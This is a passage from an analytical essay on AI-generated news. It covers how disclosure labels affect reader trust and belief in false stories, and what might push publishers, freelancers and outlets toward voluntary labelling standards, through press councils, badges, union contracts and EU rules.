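Readers' opinions about trust matter most to publishers if they change what people read and pay for, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Prajod and colleagues offered readers subscriptions to an invented outlet, so nobody spent money. Their readers checked more sources when they saw notices, but said in interviews that they did so mainly out of interest in the topic and secondarily out of suspicion. In the conference paper *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), the effect of disclosure on whether people clicked "read more" depended on whether the story was about politics, health or finance.

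Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2026), in *AI in the Newsroom*, looked at whole outlets instead of single articles. They described a fictional news site to 1,261 Germans and varied whether generative AI or trained journalists produced its news. According to Prajod and colleagues' summary of what appears to be the same experiment, people trusted the AI outlet less, especially for political news, and were less willing to accept advertisements from it. An outlet with no journalists is a much stronger treatment than a label on one article, and the result fits the survey figure of 12% better than the experience of USA Today.

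Not disclosing AI use can also reduce trust if readers find out. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* describes an experiment with 997 people in which a byline crediting AI, alone or with a human, did not significantly change the article's credibility. When participants learned only afterwards that the publisher had concealed AI use, they rated both the article and its source as less credible. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports a similar pattern among 1,500 people who read public health messages. Telling them in advance that AI had written the message made it less credible, and they retained 17% less of the information. But their opinion of the institution remained stable, whereas finding out later substantially damaged it.

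That loss of information is worrying for health advice, and I don't know whether it also happens with news. In the same experiment, people who read a professional-looking message with no notice did not suspect AI. This may tempt publishers not to disclose voluntarily, since concealment harms them only if somebody exposes it.

### Is lower trust a mistake?

Trust should fall if labelled articles are less reliable, though researchers often treat the loss of trust as a problem for publishers to solve. The audit of American newspapers found invented claims about eight times as often in articles classed as AI-generated as in those classed as human-written. Compared with that difference, a drop in trust of 0.4 points out of 10 looks too small.

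The comparison is unfair to publishers that label their AI articles, though. Nearly all of the AI articles in the audit carried no notice, and many came from newspapers that used AI heavily. An outlet that discloses its use of AI may also check its copy more carefully. A fair comparison would need the error rate of labelled articles, but the audit found too few to measure it.

Readers also did not behave as if they were allowing for errors. In Toff and Simon's experiment, they rated the labelled articles as accurate as the unlabelled ones but trusted the outlet less. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024), a survey experiment with 599 Swiss participants, found that people's views of the articles' quality did not explain their willingness to read AI-generated news. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, which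 is not specific to news, attributes the loss of trust to concerns about legitimacy. People expect a person to do certain kinds of work, and learning that a machine did it bothers them even if they see nothing wrong with the result.

Readers can reasonably trust an outlet less after seeing a label. If the Alder Bridge site labels its story about the swimming pool, a reader can believe the four-to-three vote and still think less of the site after learning that it sent nobody to the meeting. Readers who knew more about journalism reacted more strongly in both Toff and Simon's experiment and the first Trusting News test, as one would expect if people were noticing missing reporting. This doesn't prove the point, because those readers may simply be more attached to journalists.

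The penalty is a mistake when the labelled work deserves more trust. The same label could appear on the checked Alder Bridge story and on the version with an invented quotation from Ruth Amberley. Readers who used a source list could tell the two apart by opening the council's minutes and finding that Amberley said nothing of the kind. But a list can also reassure people who never open it.

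## Do labels keep readers from believing false stories?

In experiments, AI labels lower belief in false stories a little, but they usually lower belief in true ones by about as much. Labels also cause a small loss of trust, which would be justified if they stopped readers from believing false stories.

### Labels about origin and labels about truth

An *origin label*, such as "AI-generated", describes how an item was made, while a *truth label*, such as "false" or "disputed", gives the conclusion somebody reached after checking it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, separates the two because knowing where a text came from does not settle whether it is true.

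In Alder Bridge, an "AI-generated" label would go on the accurate AI-written report of the council's vote, but not on the invented story about the mayor's brother if a person wrote it. Only a label that marked stories as true or false would warn readers that the story about the brother was invented.

Suppose that 100 people each read the same 100 headlines. AI wrote 20 of them, of which 8 are false, and people wrote 80, of which 4 are false. The shares that are false are close to the shares of articles with an invented claim in the American newspaper audit, though one invented claim does not make a whole story false. Suppose also that an "AI-generated" label on a headline leads 3 of the 100 readers to stop believing it, while a "false" label leads 9 to do so. Fact-checkers make no mistakes but have time to find only half of the false headlines.

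| Headlines | Number | Beliefs lost if all AI headlines carry "AI-generated" | Beliefs lost if fact-checkers mark half the false ones "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, false | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| AI-written, true | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Human-written, false | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Human-written, true | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The origin labels remove 24 false beliefs and 36 true ones, and don't reduce belief in the false headlines that people wrote. The truth labels remove 54 false beliefs and no true ones. Origin labels are still worthwhile here if believing a false headline does more than 1.5 times as much harm as doubting a true one. In general, if a share *q* of the AI-written headlines is false, the ratio of these harms has to exceed (1 − *q*)/*q*. That threshold is 9 if a tenth of them are false, so origin labels help least at outlets that check their AI copy carefully.

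### Headlines and articles

The 3 and the 9 in the example are rounded from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), which reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were true, and ChatGPT had rewritten half of them. Depending on the group, the researchers put an AI label on all the AI headlines, on only some of them, or on some AI and some human headlines, or put a "false" label on only the false headlines. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, and the "false" label lowered them by 9.33.

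The AI label's effect was similar for true and false headlines, so it did not help readers tell them apart.

The second experiment explained the label to some participants. The label had no significant effect on ratings from people who learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among those who learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much among those who got no explanation. A newsroom that explains its limited use of AI can probably avoid most of the drop in ratings for its true stories, but the same explanation on a false story would also prevent the extra doubt.

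Both experiments used volunteers from a paid research website. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Each read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that resembled BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but not support for it.

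Some participants read a balanced article and others read one that mentioned only the benefits. Readers had more reason to doubt the one-sided version, but the label did not lower its rating significantly more than that of the balanced one. The experiment had no false version of the article, so it measured how a label affects belief but did not test whether it protects readers from false stories.

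### Images and video

An origin label is more relevant to truth when it is on a picture, because a photograph of an arrest is evidence that somebody was arrested, while an AI-generated picture is not. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts containing AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "false" and 0.27 for "manipulated". The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

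The plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, but the labels "false" and "manipulated" made them less willing to share it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, cites two newer papers in which engagement with labelled content fell, so the effect on sharing is unsettled.

Because every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, any fall in belief counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) added true claims and human-made images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels, a third of which were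 wrong.

As intended, labels helped people reject false claims with AI images. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But they also seem to have treated the labels as a judgement of whether the claim was true. People who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the overall result with *d′*, a standard index of how well people tell two things apart:

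*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims that the person believes, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who believed 30% of the false claims would believe about 48% of the true ones at the first score and 45% at the second. The drop is small and only just statistically significant.

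The design made it almost impossible for the labels to help readers judge which posts were true, because exactly half of the posts with AI images were true, as were half of those with human-made images. Altay and Gilardi balanced their headlines in the same way. If labelled items in real life are false more often than others, the same reaction could improve people's judgement. These experiments are good evidence of how readers react to a label, but whether that reaction helps them depends on how many labelled stories in real life are false, which no survey experiment can measure.

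A clear warning that an event is fabricated does not erase its influence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a one-minute deepfake, a video altered with AI, in which a fictional local official admits taking a bribe, and filmed a real version with an actor. The table shows the share of participants in one of their three experiments who judged the official guilty because of the video.

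| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Only 10.4% did so after a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence, a far larger reduction than an "AI-generated" label produced for a headline. But many people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. In another experiment, 28 of 52 such people cited its content as a reason for finding the official guilty.

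The result may exaggerate the problem, because the official and the scenario were invented and some participants may have treated the video as part of the plot. Only about 40 people watched each version. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* likewise found a modest effect from a warning, although in one experiment the warning worked better when the person shown seemed highly credible.

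### Messages that keep their force

A text can change people's minds even when they doubt it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans for their opinion of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message about it. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

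The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Over 90% of those who saw the label believed it, but it didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some suspicion. However, among older people, messages with the AI label were about 3 points less persuasive than those with the human label.

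This experiment did not test whether labels protect people from false claims, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. The participants were responding to accurate arguments, and a reader has no reason to reject an accurate argument because a machine wrote it. The experiment does show that labels are a poor defence against large amounts of persuasive AI text.

Labels don't seem to make chatbots less persuasive either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among those who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw an AI notice modelled on EU rules, though 97.8% of the second group remembered the notice afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. This suggests that people care more about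 the motive behind a message than about whether AI produced it, but people who run fake local newspapers are unlikely to disclose their motives.

### What happens to stories without a label

Readers may treat a missing warning as a sign that a story is accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) identified this problem with fact-check warnings and showed that even perfectly rational readers would make the same inference.

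Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true and 50 are false, and that fact-checkers examine half of each and mark only the 25 false ones they find. Of the 75 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so a reader who knows how the system works should raise their estimate that an unmarked headline is true from one half to two thirds. That estimate is right on average, but it also makes the 25 unchecked false headlines more believable. If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 true headlines they examined as "true", half of the unmarked headlines are true, and the effect disappears.

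Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings on 5,271 Americans, some of whom saw half of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". With accuracy ratings rescaled to 0–1, the mark lowered belief in a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Belief in unmarked false headlines rose to 0.229, and belief in unmarked true ones rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Overall, the gain for unmarked headlines was about a third of the loss for marked ones. If that ratio always held, warnings would increase total belief in false headlines whenever fact-checkers marked fewer than a quarter of them. It probably wouldn't hold, since people who rarely see warnings have less reason to draw conclusions from their absence.

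The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on three quarters of the false headlines. The stamp cut willingness to share from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share the unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. Adding "TRUE" stamps eliminated the rise, as the model predicted.

Studies disagree on whether labelling some content as AI-generated changes how people judge unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, even after telling participants in the second that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label. But in two survey experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.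 Similarly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels raised belief in false claims with human-made images.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first study used text and the other two used images. Altay and Gilardi argue that people already assume a person wrote an unlabelled headline, so they learn nothing from a missing label. People who know that realistic pictures can be fake do learn something from a missing label if they think a platform has checked for AI. As AI writing becomes common, people may be less likely to assume that a person wrote unlabelled text, and unlabelled articles could then gain the same undeserved credibility as unlabelled images.

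### The case for labelling anyway

The best argument for origin labels is that they help readers decide which stories to doubt. Readers cannot do this well on their own. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, which covered 27 European countries, participants judged 47% of AI-generated headlines mostly or completely real, compared with 44% of human-written ones. In the example of 100 headlines, the 20 that AI wrote include 8 of the 12 false ones. A reader who checked those 20 against another source would find all 8, while a reader who checked 20 at random would find two or three false headlines.

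This argument depends on labels prompting readers to check stories, not on labels lowering belief. Few of the experiments measured checking. Readers in Prajod and colleagues' small study looked up more sources when they saw a notice, though suspicion was not their main reason.

Professional fact-checkers could save time in the same way. Pennycook and colleagues point out that producing misinformation is much easier than assessing it, so truth labels will always reach only a fraction of false stories. A publisher can add an origin label in seconds because it knows how the story was made. None of these experiments tested whether labels make fact-checkers faster, and labels can save time only if publishers use them. At the rate of disclosure in the American newspaper audit, fewer than one of the 20 AI-written headlines would carry a label.

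Labels might also build habits over months or years, such as checking a quotation before repeating it. Most of these experiments lasted only a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about this. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning lowered belief in the deepfake by 24 percentage points and in the real video by only 8, which is weak evidence in favour, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. They advise against such warnings because they fear general cynicism about video. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises earlier research in which general warnings reduced belief in true news as well as false.

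A single session with labels doesn't seem to improve readers' habits or make them cynical. Trust in the news did not change in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, and concern about misinformation did not rise in Wang and colleagues'. Wittenberg and colleagues note, from research on other kinds of warning, that repetition could make labels less effective. In the British experiment, people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI reacted less to the label than those who had not, so the label's effect may shrink as people become familiar with AI.

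## What could make publishers follow a voluntary standard?

A publisher that labels an AI article loses a little trust at once, while one that hides its use of AI loses trust only if somebody finds out. Voluntary standards work when hiding AI use harms a publisher more than labelling it does, and several institutions could help bring that about.

### The publisher's calculation

Let *d* be the share of its readers that an outlet loses by disclosing its use of AI. Let *q* be the chance that hidden use comes to light, and *L* the extra share of readers that the outlet loses if it does. Disclosure costs *d* for certain, while hiding costs *qL* on average. A publisher that cares only about keeping readers will therefore disclose if

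*d* < *qL*,

which is the same as *q* > *d*/*L*.

If a publisher would lose 2% of its readers by disclosing its use of AI and 20% by being caught hiding it, it keeps more readers on average by disclosing only when the chance of being caught is above 10%. These figures are illustrative, because the experiments on labels mostly measured trust ratings, not cancelled subscriptions. The table shows the chance of being caught above which disclosure keeps more readers.

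| Readers lost by disclosing | Exposure costs 5% | Exposure costs 20% | Exposure costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 5% | Disclosure never pays | 25% | 10% |

The more AI-generated articles an outlet publishes without disclosure, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each article has a one in a thousand chance of being exposed, an outlet with 100 of them has about a 10% chance of exposure, and one with 500 has a 39% chance. Heavy users should therefore be the first to disclose, but the ten whom Russell and colleagues studied told their readers nothing. Either the chance per article is much lower than one in a thousand, or reporters don't expect exposure to do them much harm.

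Well-known writers at national papers are the most likely to be caught using AI. In August 2026 people on social media suspected that AI had written a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller. Pangram rated it 100% AI, and Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write it. Most AI text in the American audit appeared in small local papers, which attract far less scrutiny.

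The consequences of exposure also vary. Tobitt reports that the Journal's opinion editor defended the Druckenmiller piece as the author's genuine opinion, and the paper had no published AI rules for contributors. Two months earlier, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026), the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel deleted several columns that its former editor-in-chief, Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, had used AI to compose, and stopped publishing him until further notice.

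The Casdorff case shows a weakness of the model, which treats an outlet as one person. In practice, the decision to hide the use of AI is often made by a writer, while the outlet loses readers. A rule that threatens only the outlet may not deter the writer.

A common standard could lower *d*, because readers who would switch to a rival without labels can't do so if every rival labels too. ARD's *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* announces that Germany's public broadcasters ARD and ZDF and the private broadcasters' association VAUNET have agreed on joint guidelines for labelling AI content. They did so to carry out the EU's transparency rules, so the agreement is little evidence of whether competitors would agree on labels without a law.

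### Why silence does not give publishers away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that an audience can treat silence as bad news, which gives everyone a reason to disclose. Suppose five newspapers use AI for 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their articles. Readers prefer less AI and know this range but not which paper is which. A paper may keep its figure secret, but any figure it publishes must be true.

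Five papers might use AI at rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If none publishes its figure, readers assume that each uses the average, 20%. The papers at 0% and 10% therefore do better by publishing theirs. Readers then assume that the other three average 30%, so the paper at 20% publishes too. The last two average 35%, so the paper at 30% publishes, and readers can work out that the remaining one uses 40%, even though no rule required any paper to disclose.

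The argument assumes that statements are truthful, that making them costs nothing, and that the audience knows there is something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in 1985. In Dye's model, managers sometimes have private information about their company and sometimes have none, and investors can't tell which. When managers say nothing, investors lower their valuation of the company only a little, because it may have nothing to report. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without investors knowing that they are withholding it.

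A reader of an unlabelled article is in the same position as Dye's investors. In the American audit, 9.1% of articles contained AI text, and authors disclosed it in about 3.5% of the flagged articles that the researchers checked. So a reader who sees no label should put the chance of AI text at 8.8%, and a label raises it to 100%. A publisher that discloses AI text therefore loses much of the reader's good opinion, while one that stays silent loses almost none.

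This could change as AI writing spreads. If half of all articles contained AI text and publishers labelled as few of them as now, a reader should assume a 49% chance that an unlabelled article contains AI text. Readers would then learn less from a label, and *d* should shrink. For now, not labelling counts against a publisher only if outsiders can uncover hidden AI use, or if publishers that don't use AI can prove they don't.

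### Press councils

Press councils could make exposure more likely and more damaging, because any reader can complain and an outlet that loses is supposed to publish the ruling. But their codes rarely prohibit undisclosed AI writing. Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) describes an early case before the German Press Council. The magazine Lisa had published a supplement of 99 AI-generated pasta recipes with AI-generated pictures of the dishes. The council reprimanded Lisa because the unlabelled pictures misled readers about what was real. It found no breach in the recipes, because its code did not require labels on text.

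The council made that position explicit in September 2024 by adding two sentences to the preamble of its code that make newsrooms responsible for everything they publish, including AI content. Its spokesman Manfred Protze explained in Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) that who produced an article, and with what tools, makes no difference to a complaint.

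AI text can still break the code in other ways. In March 2026 the council reprimanded Business Insider's German site over a first-person account of working from home with a toddler, whose named author was AI. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) lists serious breaches of the duties of truthfulness, care and correction. The offence was inventing the mother, so a real mother who gave her notes to a chatbot and signed the result would probably have broken no rule.

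The Tagesspiegel affair did not change the council's mind, and within days it came out against a general duty to label AI text (ntv, *Presserat lehnt generelle Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Texte ab*, 2026). A good argument for this is that readers care most about whether a story is true and fair, which the code already covers. But without such a duty, a German reader whose only complaint is that a publisher hid its use of AI has no case, so the threat of a ruling adds nothing to *L*.

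The Dutch-speaking press council in Belgium was the first in Europe to put a guideline on AI in its code, according to the European Federation of Journalists. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which most large newspaper groups have joined, has kept its existing code. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code's accuracy clause covers misleading attribution and that readers may complain about articles they suspect of relying on AI. A fake byline could fall under that clause, but an accurate, unlabelled AI draft probably wouldn't.

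Councils also depend on someone noticing a breach. The German council does not monitor the press itself and acts only on complaints, according to *70 Jahre Selbstkontrolle* (Grimberg, 2026), an interview with its managing director, Roman Portack. The council received more than 2,600 complaints in the previous year, a lot for committees of volunteers, but readers don't complain about AI text that they take for a reporter's work.

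The Express had seven complaints upheld by the British press regulator IPSO in 2024, the most of any title. Press Gazette's *Express had most IPSO breaches in 2024* also reports around 100 articles from IPSO members that contained fictitious information from dubious PR companies. The two numbers measure different things, but the low number of upheld complaints at even the worst title suggests that most of those articles never led to a ruling.

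Even a successful complaint has limited consequences. One national council, in answers published by presscouncils.eu, says it has no financial sanctions and depends on the confidence of the industry and the public. German outlets publish more than 80% of the reprimands against them, and Portack attributes most of the failures to publish to smaller outlets with little experience of the process. Mey (2026), in *„Digitale Leichen“* ("digital corpses"), argues that the German council's own rules ensure that hardly anyone learns of a reprimand for an online article. Mey's example is a false Bild.de headline from three years earlier about demonstrators calling for the bombing of Israel.

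Rulings also arrive late. Cases at the Swiss Press Council took a year and a half on average, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (Schweizer Presserat, 2026). Few readers would still remember an article by the time the correction appeared. The council received 178 complaints in 2025 and upheld 20 of them in whole or in part, and two outlets did not publish the finding against them.

A British case shows that a press council may learn little about how a story came to be published, even when it upholds a complaint. In May 2025 the Telegraph published a story about a banker's family on £345,000 a year who could no longer afford five holidays because of school fees. A freelance journalist, Ian Fraser, could find no trace of the couple and noticed that the family photographs were old stock images. IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) upheld his complaint nine months later and required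 the newspaper to publish the ruling. Press Gazette's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* reports that the newspaper would not tell IPSO how the story had got into the paper. Readers had suspected AI, but Press Gazette, not IPSO, established that a journalist had written the story after a telephone interview with a man who gave a false name.

In Germany, the law gives online publishers a reason to join self-regulation schemes. Since a 2020 reform, outlets that submit to recognised self-regulation have largely avoided supervision by the state media authorities. Portack says interest has grown since then.

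### Certificates and "human-made" badges

Certification could solve Dye's problem by letting outlets that have no AI use to disclose prove it. Suppose that 80% of human-written articles carried a reliable badge. On the American audit's figures, a reader who saw an article without one should then put the chance of AI text at 33%, up from 8.8%. The more outlets joined, the worse it would look to stay out, much as in the example of the five newspapers.

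The largest existing scheme, the Journalism Trust Initiative, certifies whole outlets. Reporters Without Borders set it up, and its standard dates from 2019. An outlet answers a questionnaire about its ownership, income and editorial procedures, publishes the answers, and then has an outside auditor check them. The incentive to join comes from advertisers, donors, search engines and others that choose to favour certified outlets. Well over a thousand outlets have begun the process, but only a small minority have passed the audit. An audit every year or two can confirm that an outlet has a rule on human review, but it can hardly confirm that editors follow it.

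Press Gazette's scheme, Made by Humans, checks individual articles. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a platform that combines Pangram with other detectors and connects to the software in which editors prepare articles. The platform warns editors who are about to publish something that looks AI-generated. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use, and 87% thought that a "human-made" guarantee would increase readers' trust. However, the experiments with "no AI used" notices found little or no gain in trust.

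An article that passes the checks can carry a badge linking to a certificate. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, reports that an editor can override a warning after reviewing the material, and that the system records which checks took place. That record could make an outlet's staff more careful, since a colleague could later see who overrode which warning.

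The scheme is weaker as proof to outsiders. Press Gazette calls itself independently verified, but it owns half of the venture that verifies it. Abu-Fadel found no mention of an outside audit or of error rates. If the detector passed some AI text, that text would carry a badge that readers trust. This nearly happened when two detectors rated Wired's story by the fake freelancer Margaux Blanchard as probably human.

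A badge for human writing also doesn't vouch for the facts. The Telegraph's story about the banker's family would have deserved one.

Publishers can use a different badge for AI-assisted articles, but an outlet that wants to look good has little reason to display it and can publish those articles without a badge. A missing badge becomes suspicious only once most human-written articles carry one. In November 2026, Press Gazette was the only outlet using the system publicly, and several others were testing it.

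### Union contracts

A union learns about a new AI tool from members who work at the publisher, so it doesn't have to rely on detection software or attentive readers. Journalists at Politico, an American political news site, ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

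NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that Politico launched two products without following these terms. "Live Summaries" posted AI text near the top of the home page during the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate. No editor read the summaries first, and Politico did not correct the factual errors in them. The other tool, Report-Builder, gave paying subscribers 500-word reports that cited the journalists' own articles and contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors".

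The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention, and Politico used the summaries again at the debate in October. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled against the company, finding that where accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". After months of further talks, Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This is a heavier consequence than any press council has imposed over AI.

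Embarrassment alone might not have been enough to sway Politico, which belongs to Axel Springer, the owner of Business Insider. When the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted an opinion piece that a German state premier had created with AI's help, Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, had AI write a polemic against the decision and published it under his own name. DW quotes Döpfner comparing the newspaper to a stagecoach lobby that wants to ban the car. A company led by someone with that view has little to fear from being found to have used AI, but it must still honour its contracts.

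The remedy has limits. Politico's tools stayed in dispute for more than a year, and the public account of the ruling comes mainly from the union that won. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also relies on the union for the arbitrator's findings. The findings the union lists concern human editing and the union's right to bargain, not notices to readers, so the case is a precedent for checking AI copy but not for labelling it.

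Contracts protect readers only where journalists have a union strong enough to win such terms. Politico's unit had more than 270 members in late 2025. Another NewsGuild unit, at the publisher Ziff Davis, has also won AI guardrails, according to the NewsGuild's parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Small local papers, which have the highest share of AI text in the American audit, are much less likely to have a union. Staff also have no reason to report AI use they chose themselves. As far as anyone knows, management did not impose AI on the ten reporters in the audit who used it heavily, and a union would be more likely to defend them than to expose them.

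### Terms for freelancers and suppliers

About half of the known cases of AI gone wrong involve outside contributors. Their incentives differ from a publisher's because, under a strict ban, they can lose money by admitting AI use. Suppose a freelancer has used AI on an article worth £300, for an outlet that bans it, and expects another £3,000 of work from the same editor. The freelancer loses the £300 by admitting the AI use and risks the £3,000 by hiding it. Hiding it is therefore the better choice financially unless the chance of exposure is above 10%, the same threshold as in the publisher's case.

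An outlet that accepted some disclosed uses of AI would remove most of the penalty for admitting them. Freelancers would then have a reason to disclose even if they were unlikely to be caught. But the outlet's editors would have to publish, or at least consider, text that AI helped to write, and papers such as the Sydney Morning Herald don't want to. In June 2026 the Herald removed an opinion piece by an academic who had fed AI 40,000 words of her own material and built the early drafts on its output. She maintained that AI had helped her write the piece but had not written it.

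Established freelancers can lose work if their use of AI is exposed. Tobitt reports that the New York Times stopped working with a book reviewer in 2026 after a reader noticed passages resembling a Guardian review of the same novel. An AI tool had put them into the draft. But the threat of exposure does little to deter someone using a fake persona, who can return under another name. After the Mississippi Free Press discovered its fake columnist, the opinion editor pulled three more columns that showed similar signs.

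Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that contributors should disclose whether and how they used AI, but that editors can't rely on what contributors tell them. Editors can't rely on the word of companies that sell content either. Neither King Features' ban on AI nor AdVon's assurance of human writers gave the buyer any way to check. A contract would do more if it let the buyer see notes and contact the people quoted, and if it made the supplier pay for corrections. The first term would make suppliers more likely to be caught, and the second would make being caught more expensive, but the copy would also cost more.

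### Protection from removal under the Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the EU's European Media Freedom Act offers outlets a reward for following standards. It applies to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before such a platform suspends an outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it normally has to give its reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. To qualify for this protection, an outlet declares that it is open about its ownership, is editorially independent, and either answers to a regulator or follows a widely recognised code. It also declares that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

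The declaration is easy to make. Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), outlets tick boxes in a standard questionnaire. They may add information about how they review AI content, such as which staff are responsible, but platforms can't reject a declaration because it lacks supporting documents. "Editorial control" is also a looser condition than human review, and an outlet could argue that an editor exercised it by approving the AI tool and sampling its output. The declaration doesn't oblige an outlet to tell readers about its use of AI.

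Outsiders can challenge a false declaration. Platforms have to publish declarations in machine-readable form, and fact-checking organisations can flag an outlet that doesn't follow its declaration. The platform should then ask the regulator or press council to confirm the problem, and may withdraw the protection if the outlet no longer meets the conditions. A chatbot's reply left in the middle of an article, as Tobitt found in the Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia, would be good evidence that nobody had read the article properly. The guidelines don't specify how many such articles would disqualify an outlet.

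The reward is probably too small to change much by itself. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends an outlet once every twenty years, and the outlet loses a tenth of a year's readers each time. Even if the 24 hours always prevented the suspension, the protection would save only 0.5% of readers a year. It would help more at outlets that cover wars or sex crimes, where platforms are more likely to apply their rules on violent or sexual content to legitimate reporting.

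The indirect effect on press councils may matter more. An outlet can meet the condition on codes by belonging to a council. If the council confirms this, the platform should accept the declaration at once, provided that the outlet meets the other conditions. Councils can also notify platforms directly when an outlet breaks its declaration. If the German council found that an outlet had published AI text without any review, it could therefore threaten more than a reprimand that few people see. The Commission published the guidelines only in February 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

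### The precedent of sponsored articles

Publishers have long faced a similar choice over sponsored articles, which look like news but are paid for by an advertiser. Readers can't see the payment, and a clear label makes the article less persuasive, so both the publisher and the advertiser gain from an unclear one. Press codes require outlets to separate advertising from journalism. Many countries also require this by law, whereas AI labels on text are mostly not a legal requirement, so it should be easier to get publishers to label sponsored articles clearly.

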